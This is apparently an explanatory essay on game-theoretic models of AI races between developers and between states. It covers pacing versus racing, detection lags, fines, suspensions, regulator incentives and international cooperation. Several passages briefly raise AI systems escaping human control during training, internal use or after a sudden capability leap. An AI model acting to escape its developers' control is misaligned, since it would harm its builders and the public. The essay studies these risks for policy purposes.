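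Until then, firm i earns profit at the rate exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ), where j is its rival. A firm's own capability raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's capability lowers it at rate β. Fudenberg and Koh take α to be larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance together. Development costs nothing, and the firms discount future profit at rate r.

The paper compares two plans. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, what they do depends on their position:

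| Position | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Tied, below the safety threshold | Both race until they reach it |
| Tied, on the threshold | Both advance at speed g, which keeps the risk at zero |
| Tied, above the threshold but within a boundary | Both pause until safety catches up |
| Tied, beyond the boundary | Both race |
| One firm ahead | The follower races. The leader races to the distance above safety that suits it best, then pauses until safety or the follower catches up |

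The boundary is how far safety can fall behind before racing becomes worth more to the firms than waiting. Beyond it, a pause would sacrifice too much growth and still leave the firms exposed for a long time. A leader may also do best by never stopping. A slowdown that would have held if it had started early can therefore fail to start, even though the firms are following the plan called pacing.

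The follower's sprint adds no danger, but it means that the leader pays for the slowdown with its lead.

### When pacing is an equilibrium

In the simplest case, the hazard λ is constant above the threshold. Suppose the firms start level with each other and with safety. If both pace forever, their profits grow without risk at rate g(α − β), and each unit of current profit is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). If both race forever, profits grow faster, at rate α − β, but the hazard acts as extra discounting, so each unit is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ). Pacing is worth more when λ exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), the growth that firms give up by slowing together.

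A firm that slows to speed g while its rival races gives up growth of (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress continues to reduce its profit. That is more than the (1 − g)(α − β) it gives up when both firms slow. These two losses are the cutoffs between the low, intermediate and high ranges of risk in the paper's main theorem, which covers plans that depend only on the current state. Pacing is an equilibrium when the hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and racing is one when the hazard is at most (1 − g)α. Below the lower cutoff, no equilibrium in such plans has the firms pacing for ever if they start tied on the threshold.

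When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable. In one example, with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, this equivalent hazard is 0.9 and the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Per unit of current profit, joint pacing is worth 0.400 and joint racing 0.345. A firm with a small lead gets only 0.340 if it slows against a rival determined to race, then speeds up again once the rival has drawn level. Both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring about joint pacing by slowing on its own.

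Below the lower cutoff, both firms prefer joint racing to joint pacing, so the situation is a deadlock. Above it, both prefer joint pacing, and pacing is an equilibrium. There is therefore no range where the firms want a permanent slowdown but cannot sustain one, as they would in a prisoner's dilemma.

Fudenberg and Koh also prove this for a wider class of profit functions, provided the hazard is low enough for racing to remain a credible threat. Firms tied at the threshold can then sustain permanent pacing if and only if each values it at least as much as joint racing, and a grim trigger is enough to sustain it. The dilemma disappears because a rival can respond at once, so a firm never races alone for long enough to profit. Faster responses have a similar effect in the round-by-round game, where the minimum δ needed to sustain pacing falls towards zero as the response time shrinks.

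When the danger is low, firms cannot sustain a slowdown even with more elaborate plans in which they react to the whole history of play. If they also discount the future heavily enough, every equilibrium that starts from a tie on the threshold is a permanent race. In part of the intermediate range, some of these plans give both firms a higher payoff than pacing does because the firms take turns at risky development, so cooperation is not necessarily safe.

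Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms give up less growth. In the example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers one cutoff from 0.5 to 0.1 and the other from 1 to 0.2. But if the hazard grows in proportion to distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can, so faster safety research alone would not end a race that each firm expects the other to continue.

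### Who bears the disaster

All of these results assume a disaster that wipes out both firms. Suppose instead that disasters could recur, and that each one destroyed a tenth of both firms' profits while the public bore the rest of the harm. If the hazard were constant, the firms would take only a tenth of it into account, so disasters would have to be ten times as frequent to reach the same cutoffs. Two firms could be in deadlock, each content to race, while the public faced a danger that neither firm would accept if it bore all the harm itself.

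In the model, no firm can win for good. A firm that falls behind can always resume and go on earning, and rivals can always respond to a leader. The model also includes only two firms, allows no new entrants, and fixes the speed of safety research. If researchers need the most capable models to study their dangers, a pause would slow X as well. If developers moved staff and computing power from capability to safety during a pause, X would rise faster, and pacing would be more attractive than the model implies.

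### Hidden models and late discovery

So far the firms have been able to see each other's capability. Fudenberg and Koh then add a lag L between building a model and deploying it, and a rival sees what the model can do only once it is deployed. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival finds out, and the rival cannot close that lead by racing afterwards. Joint pacing is still impossible below the lower cutoff, and it is possible with any lag at or above the upper one. Between the two cutoffs, it is possible only if the lag is short enough.

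Their formulas give the longest lag at which firms can sustain pacing. One unit of time is how long joint racing takes to multiply each firm's profit by about 2.7. With a constant hazard and the same values of α, β, r and g as before, this limit depends on the hazard as follows.

| Hazard | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

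These firms are very impatient, so the exact lags mean little by themselves. At a hazard of 0.9, halving the discount rate from 3 to 1.5 raises the longest lag at which a slowdown can be sustained from 0.61 to 1.41. The more important result is that developers that only just prefer a slowdown need to see each other's work almost immediately.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example through embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. The evaluators would not need the power to punish, because the rivals' response would serve as the punishment. One weakness of this part of the theoretical model is its assumption that an AI system poses no danger until it is deployed. If a developer could lose control of a system during training or internal use, disaster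 might come before the rival had anything to observe.

A month earlier, the same two economists studied a harsher version of the problem in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where a firm that stops can never restart. If each firm sees immediately when another stops, every equilibrium limits how far the technology goes, provided that the danger eventually outweighs the gain from further progress. This argument extends to more than two firms. If two firms are slow enough to detect each other's stopping, both may race until disaster strikes. When detection is faster but still delayed, they do stop, but each would prefer to stop second, and the technology goes further than it would with immediate detection.

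They then let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that will never stop. Take a discount rate of 0.3, a hazard of 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. If firms detect a stop after two units of time on average, their formulas give these results:

- A firm that thinks its rival is less than 19% likely to be willing to stop will race, and so will the rival.
- Between 19% and 47%, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria.
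- Above 47%, racing for ever is no longer an equilibrium.

Faster detection has mixed effects. If the average delay falls from two units to one, the range of trust levels at which both outcomes are possible narrows to between 25% and 29%. Firms at 35% trust can no longer end up racing forever. But firms at 22% lose the equilibrium in which both stop immediately, because the wait for proof that the other has stopped is now short enough that each would rather wait.

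### What a voluntary agreement would need

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so". Dario Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh quote the exchange as their starting point. If both men meant what they said, the models suggest that developers might be able to pause without enforcement if they had good information about one another and were confident that rivals would act on it.

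One developer might also start a slowdown alone. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a news article about *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should respond by slowing down. But a company that can quietly reverse its decision has not committed to much. An exchange may be easier to keep than a bare promise. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a self-enforcing pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, whether the pact can prevent a race depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader.

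A promise to slow down does not change the payoffs in these models. It can still matter when racing and slowing are both equilibria, because it gives each developer a reason to expect its rivals to slow. Developers then keep the promise because of how they expect rivals to respond to a breach.

Step 2 of the claim about law, that a developer which has promised to slow still gains by racing, is therefore true only in some cases. It is false if the developers prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race, care enough about the future, expect rivals to notice cheating quickly, and believe those rivals could still catch up. It is true if racing in secret for a few months could produce a lead that nobody can close, or if an outsider is likely to win the race anyway. And if the developers would lose too little in a catastrophe to want a slowdown, they have no reason to make the promise.

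## How a legal penalty changes the game

A legal penalty changes a developer's payoffs, which a promise does not do. Let q be the chance that the state detects and punishes racing, and let F be the size of the punishment in the same units as the prize. A developer that races then loses qF on average, so T becomes T − qF and P becomes P − qF. R and S stay the same as long as the state never punishes a developer that slowed.

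Slowing is the better move against a slow rival when the expected penalty, qF, exceeds T − R, and against a racing rival when it exceeds P − S. In the illustrative prisoner's dilemma, with T = 81, R = 49, P = 37.5 and S = 9, these differences are 32 and 28.5. Slowing therefore becomes dominant once the expected penalty exceeds 32, about a third of the prize. This requires F to exceed 64 if the state catches half of all violations, or 128, more than the whole prize, if it catches a quarter.

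### Why small fines fail

Suppose the fine is 20 and the state catches half of all violations. Racing alone then yields 71 and joint racing yields 27.5, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers race, the risk of catastrophe stays at 25%, and the fine only transfers some money to the state.

Fines work better where companies give up little by obeying the law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a company that can spend 100 million rupees a year on complying with India's data-protection law, or risk a penalty of 2.5 billion and a reputational loss of 1 billion. The possible loss is 35 times the cost of complying, so a 3% chance of a breach that the regulator detects and punishes is enough to make the company comply. A developer in a race gives up its chance of a lead when it complies, which is worth 32 in the illustrative model. To match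 the Indian ratio, its possible loss from breaking the law would have to be 1,120, or eleven times the prize.

Few companies could pay that. A lone racer wins only 90, so a developer with few other assets could not pay even 128, and a higher fine would deter it no further. If the state fines developers only after the race, and a catastrophe would prevent it from collecting, qF has to exceed 38 instead of 32, because two racing developers have a 25% chance of never having to pay.

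Other punishments avoid some of these problems. One is forfeiture, in which the state takes everything a violator gained from the race. The violator can always pay, but it loses only its winnings, so detection has to be reliable for forfeiture to deter racing. Once q is above about 40%, a developer no longer benefits from racing against a slow rival, but it still benefits from racing against another racer until q reaches 76%. Between those figures the game is a stag hunt, in which each developer does best by doing what the other does.

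A suspension slows a violator down however much money it has. Suppose a developer that the state catches and suspends gets a payoff of 9, the same as a developer that slowed alone. Racing against a slow rival is then no longer worthwhile if q is above 44%. Unlike a fine after the race, a suspension can also stop the dangerous work before it causes a catastrophe.

Criminal liability lets courts punish the people who make the decision. Investors might accept the risk of a large fine for a much larger prize, but they cannot serve a chief executive's prison sentence. But criminal courts require stronger proof, which lowers q, and executives who fear prison have more reason to hide what they are doing.

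A penalty that is too small to end the dilemma by itself can still help developers that expect to meet again, because the penalty and the fear of retaliation may together sustain a slowdown that neither could sustain alone. With an expected penalty of 16 in every round of racing, the minimum δ at which the threat of a future race can sustain a slowdown falls from 0.74 to 0.37. If a developer that races alone for one round also has a 20% chance of gaining a permanent lead, the same penalty lowers the minimum from 0.92 to 0.46.

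### When the law mainly provides assurance

Developers that fear a catastrophe more need a smaller penalty. The expected penalty has to exceed the larger of the two gains from racing, which gives these thresholds for four of the cases in the illustrative model:

| Game | Gain from racing if the rival slows | Gain from racing if the rival races | qF must exceed | F at 50% detection | F at 25% detection |
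|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, L = 0 | 32 | 28.5 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, L = 100 | 24 | 13.5 | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| Chicken, L = 300 | 8 | −16.5 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Stag hunt, L = 300 | −31 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 29 | 58 |

In the stag hunt, where one developer racing alone creates a 20% risk of catastrophe, an expected penalty above 14.5 removes the equilibrium in which both race. The law works mainly by assuring each developer that the other faces the same penalty. Once both have slowed, neither would gain by racing, even if the state were certain not to detect it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that raced undetected would still gain 32, so enforcement has to remain effective for as long as the slowdown lasts.

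Smaller penalties also help in a stag hunt. With an expected penalty of 10 at L = 150, a developer needs to be only 46% confident that its rival will slow, instead of 85%, for slowing to be its better choice. Both developers racing and both slowing remain equilibria.

The race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* has a similar structure when players can only be always safe or always unsafe. Both players being safe and both being unsafe are equilibria when the maximum risk of disaster is between about 52% and 92%. Two safe players earn 59 each. Its payoffs imply that an expected penalty of 21.8 would remove the unsafe equilibrium at a risk of 60%, but 1.4 would be enough at 90%, because the risk of disaster already gives players more reason to be safe.

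### What a law has that a promise lacks

A promise binds only the developers that make it. Gan calculates what happens when one of three developers adopts the pace that would be best for all of them. The other two reduce the share of their computing power devoted to capability research from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is only 27% of what would be achieved if all three were bound to the same pace. A law also applies to developers that never agreed to it and to companies that enter the industry after it passes.

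A law can also let the state obtain evidence that rivals could not get from each other, by demanding training records, inspecting data centres and questioning employees under oath. The state can punish a developer for lying or destroying records even when it cannot prove that the developer raced. These powers raise q, and doubling q from 25% to 50% halves the punishment needed.

Developers may therefore want a law that restricts them. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that someone might deliberately create an incentive for themselves to commit to a course of action. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer could consistently oppose any restriction on itself alone while supporting the same restriction on everyone, because restricting everyone would raise its payoff from 37.5 to 49.

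### Where sanctions help and where they suppress useful speed

The analysis so far has assumed that each developer works out its best move. Evolutionary game theory models a population of players that tend to copy whoever is doing better and occasionally try something at random. Researchers use it to calculate which behaviour is most common in the long run. The Anh Han of Teesside University and several co-authors have used this method to study when sanctions on unsafe AI development would help.

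Their first model, in *To regulate or not*, is a race of W rounds between two teams. A safe team pays a cost each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, s. The first to finish wins a prize B, but a team that was always unsafe loses everything with probability p. When the race is short enough for the prize to dwarf any income along the way, two thresholds follow:

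1. Two safe teams share the prize after W rounds, which gives each an average of B/(2W) per round.
2. Two unsafe teams finish s times sooner but each keeps its share with probability 1 − p, for an average of (1 − p)sB/(2W). The teams are therefore better off if all are safe when p > 1 − 1/s.
3. An unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, for an average of (1 − p)sB/W, and the safe team gets almost nothing. Adding up each behaviour's payoffs against both kinds of opponent, copying favours safety only when p > 1 − 1/(3s).

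If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%.

| Probability that an unsafe team loses everything | Better for the teams as a group | What copying leads to | Effect of sanctions on unsafe teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Suppress useful speed |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Help |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Little or none |

With more teams in the race, the middle range extends upwards and the range where safety spreads by itself disappears, because there is a greater chance that at least one team will be unsafe and win.

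The results are different in a very long race, where income from each round matters more than the final prize. Safe behaviour then often spreads without help, and teams would sometimes earn more by taking more risks. Detection also matters more than speed in a long race. Taking away a caught team's income in every later round has the same effect as catching every violation, though this longer punishment changes nothing in a short race.

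The claim that sanctions can suppress useful speed depends on whose welfare counts. The model averages the teams' payoffs and leaves out harm to the public. If each disaster also did nine times as much harm to the public as to the team, the threshold of 33% would fall to about 3%. A regulator concerned with catastrophes would therefore find unsafe speed worthwhile in far fewer cases.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models safe teams that can punish unsafe ones by slowing them down, but lose some of their own speed in doing so. A team might do this by reporting misconduct to the authorities or refusing to share its work. Such punishment reduces unsafe behaviour at intermediate levels of risk, even when the punisher loses as much speed as the violator. But when it slows the violator a lot and the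 punisher only a little, it also suppresses risk-taking that would benefit the teams when the level of risk is low.

The same paper supports suspensions over fines. Its results don't change when unsafe teams sometimes lose all their income from a round. In its main example, a round is worth 4 and the prize is worth an average of 100 per round, so losing a round's income hardly affects a team that expects to win. Only changes in speed make much difference. When risk is low, rewards that speed up safe teams avoid the loss of useful speed, but at intermediate risk, punishment is usually at least as effective.

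A voluntary scheme can also avoid this loss. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models teams that may agree in pairs to be safe. Only teams that break such an agreement are punished, so those that never commit can take risks freely. At low risk, most teams stay out and move fast. In the middle range of risk, unsafe behaviour becomes less common than under punishment without agreements, because a team that is willing to commit also races whenever its opponent refuses, so refusing doesn't give the opponent a slow rival to exploit.

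This works when an unsafe team mostly endangers itself, as the model assumes. But a catastrophe caused by a developer that never joined would also harm the developers that did, and in the model they can respond only by racing too. A law that applied to everyone could punish the outsider without starting another race.

All these models greatly simplify the industry. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing work concentrates on races with one winner, although several AI systems may coexist in different markets, and that it neglects the social setting. The paper also finds few attempts to quantify what regulation would achieve.

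### Regulators and users as players

A penalty deters nobody if the regulator doesn't impose it. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova et al., 2024) adds regulators that choose whether to enforce the rules and users who choose whether to adopt an AI system. A developer does better by complying when uxz exceeds its cost of complying, where u is the size of the punishment, x is the share of users who adopt AI and z is the share of regulators that enforce. This is the earlier penalty condition with xz in place of q.

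In the basic version of the model, z falls to zero. Regulators receive the same funding whether or not they enforce, and enforcement costs them money, so they always do better by not enforcing. A larger punishment does not help, because developers can ignore a punishment they never face.

One remedy in the paper is to reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. Under the paper's formulas, this reward shrinks as more developers comply, because there are fewer violations to catch, while the cost of monitoring remains. *Both eyes open* (2023) finds a related problem in markets where governments pay private regulators. Bounties for catching unsafe behaviour destabilise these markets. Paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss unsafe behaviour works better, because they then have a reason to keep monitoring even when most companies are safe.

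The other remedy is for users to reject AI systems when regulators have a poor record. Regulators then lose the funding that comes with adoption, which can lead to effective enforcement if enforcement does not cost too much. This remedy protects people better against faulty products than against a catastrophe, because a catastrophe can harm people who never bought the developer's products.

### Imperfect detection

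Detection is the weakest point in the penalty condition, but some models assume perfect enforcement. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) makes this assumption and finds that audits and fines increase spending on safety without using public money, although they reduce profits and might slow adoption.

A regulator can also make the opposite mistake and punish a developer that slowed. If it wrongly punishes such developers with probability f, the condition for ending the illustrative dilemma becomes (q − f)F > 32. With q at 50% and f at 10%, F has to exceed 80 instead of 64. If the regulator is as likely to punish developers that slowed as those that didn't, no fine works. This could easily happen if it judged developers only by the strength of their models, because efficient training can also produce a strong model.

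A regulator usually has more than one chance to catch a violation. If it has a 5% chance each month, it catches 26% of violations that last six months, 46% of those that last a year and 71% of those that last two years. Long races are therefore hard to hide, even from a mediocre regulator. A sprint is much easier to hide, and recursive self-improvement could make one decisive. To prevent that, a law would have to give the regulator continuous access to developers' internal work, because annual audits would come too late.

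### Rules that lag behind the technology

Legislators have to define racing, and developers may find a faster route that the definition doesn't cover. Han, Pereira and colleagues cite the Collingridge dilemma, which comes from David Collingridge's 1980 work on the social control of technology. The dilemma is that a technology's effects are hard to predict until people use it widely, and by then the technology is hard to control. The size of the penalty can also become outdated. If the prize doubles, so does the gain from racing, and a fixed fine that was just large enough to deter racing is then only half the size needed.

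A rule can fail from the start if it targets the wrong quantity. Gan considers a requirement that every developer devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%. Because safety research makes speed less dangerous, the developers race harder, raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but it would fall to 4% if the developers also kept to a common pace.

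Legislators can set the objective in the statute and let a regulator update the technical thresholds. They can also make penalties rise with a developer's revenue or the value of its lead. The regulator then has the difficult job of judging how dangerous the next models will be. Han, Pereira and colleagues suggest rewards when the risk is unclear and strong sanctions when early evidence shows that it is high. But waiting for that evidence is risky if a mistake could be irreversible.

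### Moving abroad

A developer can escape a domestic penalty by leaving the country. If moving costs less than the 32 it would gain by racing, raising the domestic fine only gives it more reason to go.

The state can discourage developers from moving abroad by making access to its market conditional on obeying the law, wherever they are based. Suppose the domestic market makes up 40% of the prize and the law excludes any developer that races. A developer that moves abroad and races while its rival stays and slows wins 90% of the remaining 60, which is worth 48.6 after allowing for the 10% risk of catastrophe, compared with 49 if it had stayed. If its rival has already moved, staying is worth 41.4, because the developer has the domestic market to itself, while following is worth only 22.5. Neither developer therefore gains by leaving, whatever its rival does. Control over specialised chips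 or skilled staff could make moving even less attractive.

This reply depends on the size of the market. If the figure were 30% instead of 40%, a developer that was the only one to leave would earn 56.7, so it would leave. Exclusion also does little against a developer that wants military or political power, or one that was always based abroad and has a government's support.

### A government that wants to race

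The state can also choose not to enforce the law. A regulator in Alalawi and colleagues' model neglects enforcement to save money, but a government that hopes to beat other countries to powerful AI has a much stronger reason. It might refuse to pass a law, exempt a favoured company or leave the regulator without staff. If developers expect this, they will treat q as close to zero, however severe the statutory penalty.

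Legislators can make such a reversal harder by giving enforcement to an independent agency, allowing private parties to sue, and requiring a public vote to suspend the rules. These measures help restrain a government that supports a slowdown in principle but is tempted to make exceptions, though they do little to stop one that has a majority for repeal.

A government worried about its lead might still accept a limited slowdown. Gan calculates that a shared pace that delays the end of the race by no more than 12 months would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, or to 6% with no time limit. How much of that delay a government would accept depends largely on what it expects other states to do in the meantime.

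## The same game between states

An effective domestic law shifts the race from developers to countries. Once the expected penalty exceeds what any developer gains by racing, every developer in the country moves at the pace the government sets, and together they act as a single player. Each government then chooses whether to slow or race.

A slowdown should be easier to sustain with fewer players, as tacit collusion is. But a law that works perfectly at home can still leave the country worse off. If the payoffs of the illustrative prisoner's dilemma applied to two countries, a government that slowed its developers while the other country raced would cut its payoff from 37.5 to 9.

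Governments also value the outcomes differently from companies. A government has reason to count more of a catastrophe's harm, since it answers for a whole population. In the earlier example, the total harm was 10,000, and if a player counted more than 400 of it, slowing was the best move whatever the rival did. A country with 4% of the world's people would count 400 even if it cared only about its own citizens. But winning may be worth more to a government, because it could bring military power as well as profit. If the prize were ten times as large, the threshold would rise to 4,000.

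Models of a race between states usually treat each country as one player. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments set national priorities and companies follow them. A slowdown law is one way to make this assumption true. Without one, companies might race even if their government wanted restraint. Even with such a law, a government is not a single decision-maker. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* lists this as a limitation and gives the example of a US party that faces a presidential election every four years and may put winning ahead of the country's long-term interests.

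### Why states have no enforcer

A regulator can punish a developer without the developer's consent, but no authority above states can make and enforce international laws. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argues that under anarchy, a policy of restraint that benefits everyone if others also show restraint may bring disaster if they do not.

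The power of international courts and councils over a state depends largely on that state's agreement. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between two states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. The United Nations Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto either. The two countries most likely to lead a race to powerful AI can therefore block a penalty against themselves. When the penalty condition for a domestic law is applied to them, q is close to zero, and no increase in F can make up for it.

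Jervis points out that each player in a prisoner's dilemma would give up its own power to defect if the others lost theirs too. A legislature can arrange this exchange for developers by binding them all at once. States would have to give up the power themselves, and a government that did so could not be sure that the others had followed. Leaders also cannot bind their successors, so a state that sincerely supports an agreement today may leave it under a new government.

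The security dilemma makes this worse, because many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. The navy that Britain needed to protect its shipping, for example, could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. A government that built powerful AI purely for defence could frighten its rivals in the same way, and they might respond by racing.

Officials can also talk themselves into a race by leaving out an option. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if only Britain built a railway (T), if only Russia did (S), and if both did (P). Two railways would cancel each other out at considerable expense, but Britain would be much worse off if only Russia built one, so he favoured building. He never mentioned the possibility that neither country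 would build (R). The argument that a country must race because its rival will race also leaves out the possibility that neither races.

How much a state fears S, the payoff for slowing alone, depends on how well it could survive being cheated. A state that can absorb the loss can wait and see what its rival does. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the United States had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead. The programme's advocates disagreed, and one warned, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain."

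States can therefore make cooperation more likely without an enforcer by raising R or S, lowering T or P, or giving each side more reason to expect restraint from the other. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* adds that the dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage and when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The second condition seems hard to meet with AI, since the same general-purpose system could be used for either.

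### A first-mover advantage and a shared cost

In the model by Abraham and colleagues, two countries each choose how fast to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all economic and military tasks. They can choose baseline development, which corresponds to slowing, or accelerated development, which corresponds to racing. Exactly one country develops AGI first and receives a payoff, A. The other adopts the technology later and receives a smaller payoff, B.

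If both choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability x, which is below 50%. Both countries pay a cost c if either accelerates, to represent dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war. The payoffs are:

- R = 0.5A + 0.5B
- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

A country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) in expected benefits by accelerating alone. If this exceeds c, T is greater than R and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, the game is a stag hunt. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 20%, the gain is 24, and the payoffs at two levels of c are:

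| c | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 74 | 50 | 26 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 40 | 60 | 44 | 20 | −4 | Stag hunt |

P is 24 higher than S in both rows, so a country whose rival accelerates always does better by accelerating too. This is because, as in the August 2026 essay, a second racer adds no danger. If the added danger took another 30 off the payoff, P in the top row would fall to 20, below S, and the game would be chicken. Abraham and colleagues mention such a change as a possible extension.

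In a repeated version of the game, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and ordinary progress brings some return along the way. If that return is the same whatever the countries do, the threat of permanent acceleration can sustain restraint in the top row as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below about 42%. At a 10% chance, a country that breaks the agreement expects 52.4, less than the 60 it would get by keeping it. At a 60% chance, it expects 64.4 from breaking the agreement, so it accelerates.

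### The case for a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman reach the stag hunt by examining the case for racing on its own terms. That case assumes that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. It also assumes that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions without defending them, and argue that together they make a race extremely dangerous:

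1. A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in capability that defeats even nuclear deterrence. If progress were gradual, rivals could keep up.
2. A nuclear-armed rival that saw such a project under way would have reason to attack its data centres or chip factories before it finished.
3. A sudden leap would leave little time to develop methods of control, and an uncontrolled system that could defeat any army would threaten the state that built it.
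4. Even a controlled system would give a few people decisive power over their own country. An American victory could end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

A state that races alone therefore faces war, loss of control and political upheaval as it pursues the prize, which lowers T below R. The paper's example has R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. (The printed matrix matches the text only if the column player's payoff comes first.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it is at least 11% confident that its rival will too. In the previous model's stag hunt, with c = 40, it would need to be 60% confident. Both percentages come from invented payoffs, but they show how much the required trust can differ from one stag hunt to another.

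Fear of a rival can still make racing rational. In another of their examples, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, but that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance China will build it. If it considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, it will build. An agreement that cut the chance of China building superintelligence below 10% would reverse that choice.

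The argument's weak point is its assumption about what states want. According to Jervis, players in a prisoner's dilemma have offensive as well as defensive reasons to defect, and a state that cares mainly about survival has few offensive ones. A government that wanted to dominate its rivals could rank T above R despite the danger, and so could one that was confident it could control its AI and deter an attack. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so their argument can't show whether such confidence would be mistaken.

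### A model with a leader and a laggard

The players in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* are two states that may differ in capability. Each either pauses, which makes its AI completely safe, or races, which brings a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. Four quantities determine the payoffs:

- **The capability gap** sets the leader's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. It is 50% if they are level.
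- **The winner's advantage, W,** runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- **The cost of catastrophe, C,** falls on both states. At C = 5, a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good.
- **Technological uncertainty, σ,** determines how much a capability advantage matters. When σ is low, even a small advantage makes victory likely.

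If the states are level and σ = 0.1, racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. With W = 1, the payoffs are then R = 0.5, T = 0.695 − 0.123C, P = 0.425 − 0.15C and S = 0.182 − 0.123C. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when C is below 1.6 and a stag hunt when C is between 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, pausing is best whatever the other state does.

The game is a stag hunt over such a wide range because a lone racer creates most of the danger. That racer wins in 82% of cases, and 15% of those wins end in catastrophe, for a total risk of 12.3%. A second racer raises the risk only to 15%.

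A capability gap changes the pattern. The paper's formulas give these ranges of C when W = 1 and σ = 0.1:

| Leader's chance if both make the same choice | Both race | Stag hunt | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | None | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | None | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | None | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

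With a moderate gap, both race over a wider range because the laggard is tempted to race. The leader would pause if the laggard did, but it knows the laggard will not. With a large gap, the leader is likely to win even if it pauses, so above 1.4 it stops racing even though the laggard continues. The paper calls this "Subversion".

Both a smaller prize and greater uncertainty favour a pause. Between evenly matched states, lowering the prize W to 0.7 reduces the threshold for leaving the prisoner's dilemma from 1.6 to 0.8. Raising the uncertainty σ to 0.2 has nearly the same effect, because racing alone then increases a state's chance of winning to only 68%. The threshold also depends on the assumed 15% risk, and would be 2.9 if the risk were 5%.

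In this model, however, one state still builds superintelligence safely and wins even when both pause, so a pause works more like a careful race. This helps to explain the laggard's behaviour, since in the bottom row pausing leaves it with only a 12% chance of winning. It might be more willing to accept an agreement under which neither state built superintelligence.

The paper argues that governments increasingly perceive C as high. It cites a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the AI safety institutes founded afterwards. These examples are weak evidence about C, because C compares a catastrophe with the value of winning. A government can worry about AI, fund an institute to test it, and still think that losing the race would be worse. Governments can also reverse their policies. President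 Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety, another of the paper's examples, in January 2025.

### A model of pure rivalry

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) is mainly about the cost of checking what AI systems produce, but it also sketches a model of an arms race. Two competing economies each value their own AI capability minus ψ (psi) times the other's, where ψ measures how much they mind a rival's progress. Work to prevent misaligned AI slows capability growth, so each economy cuts that work to the minimum. Catalini and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma.

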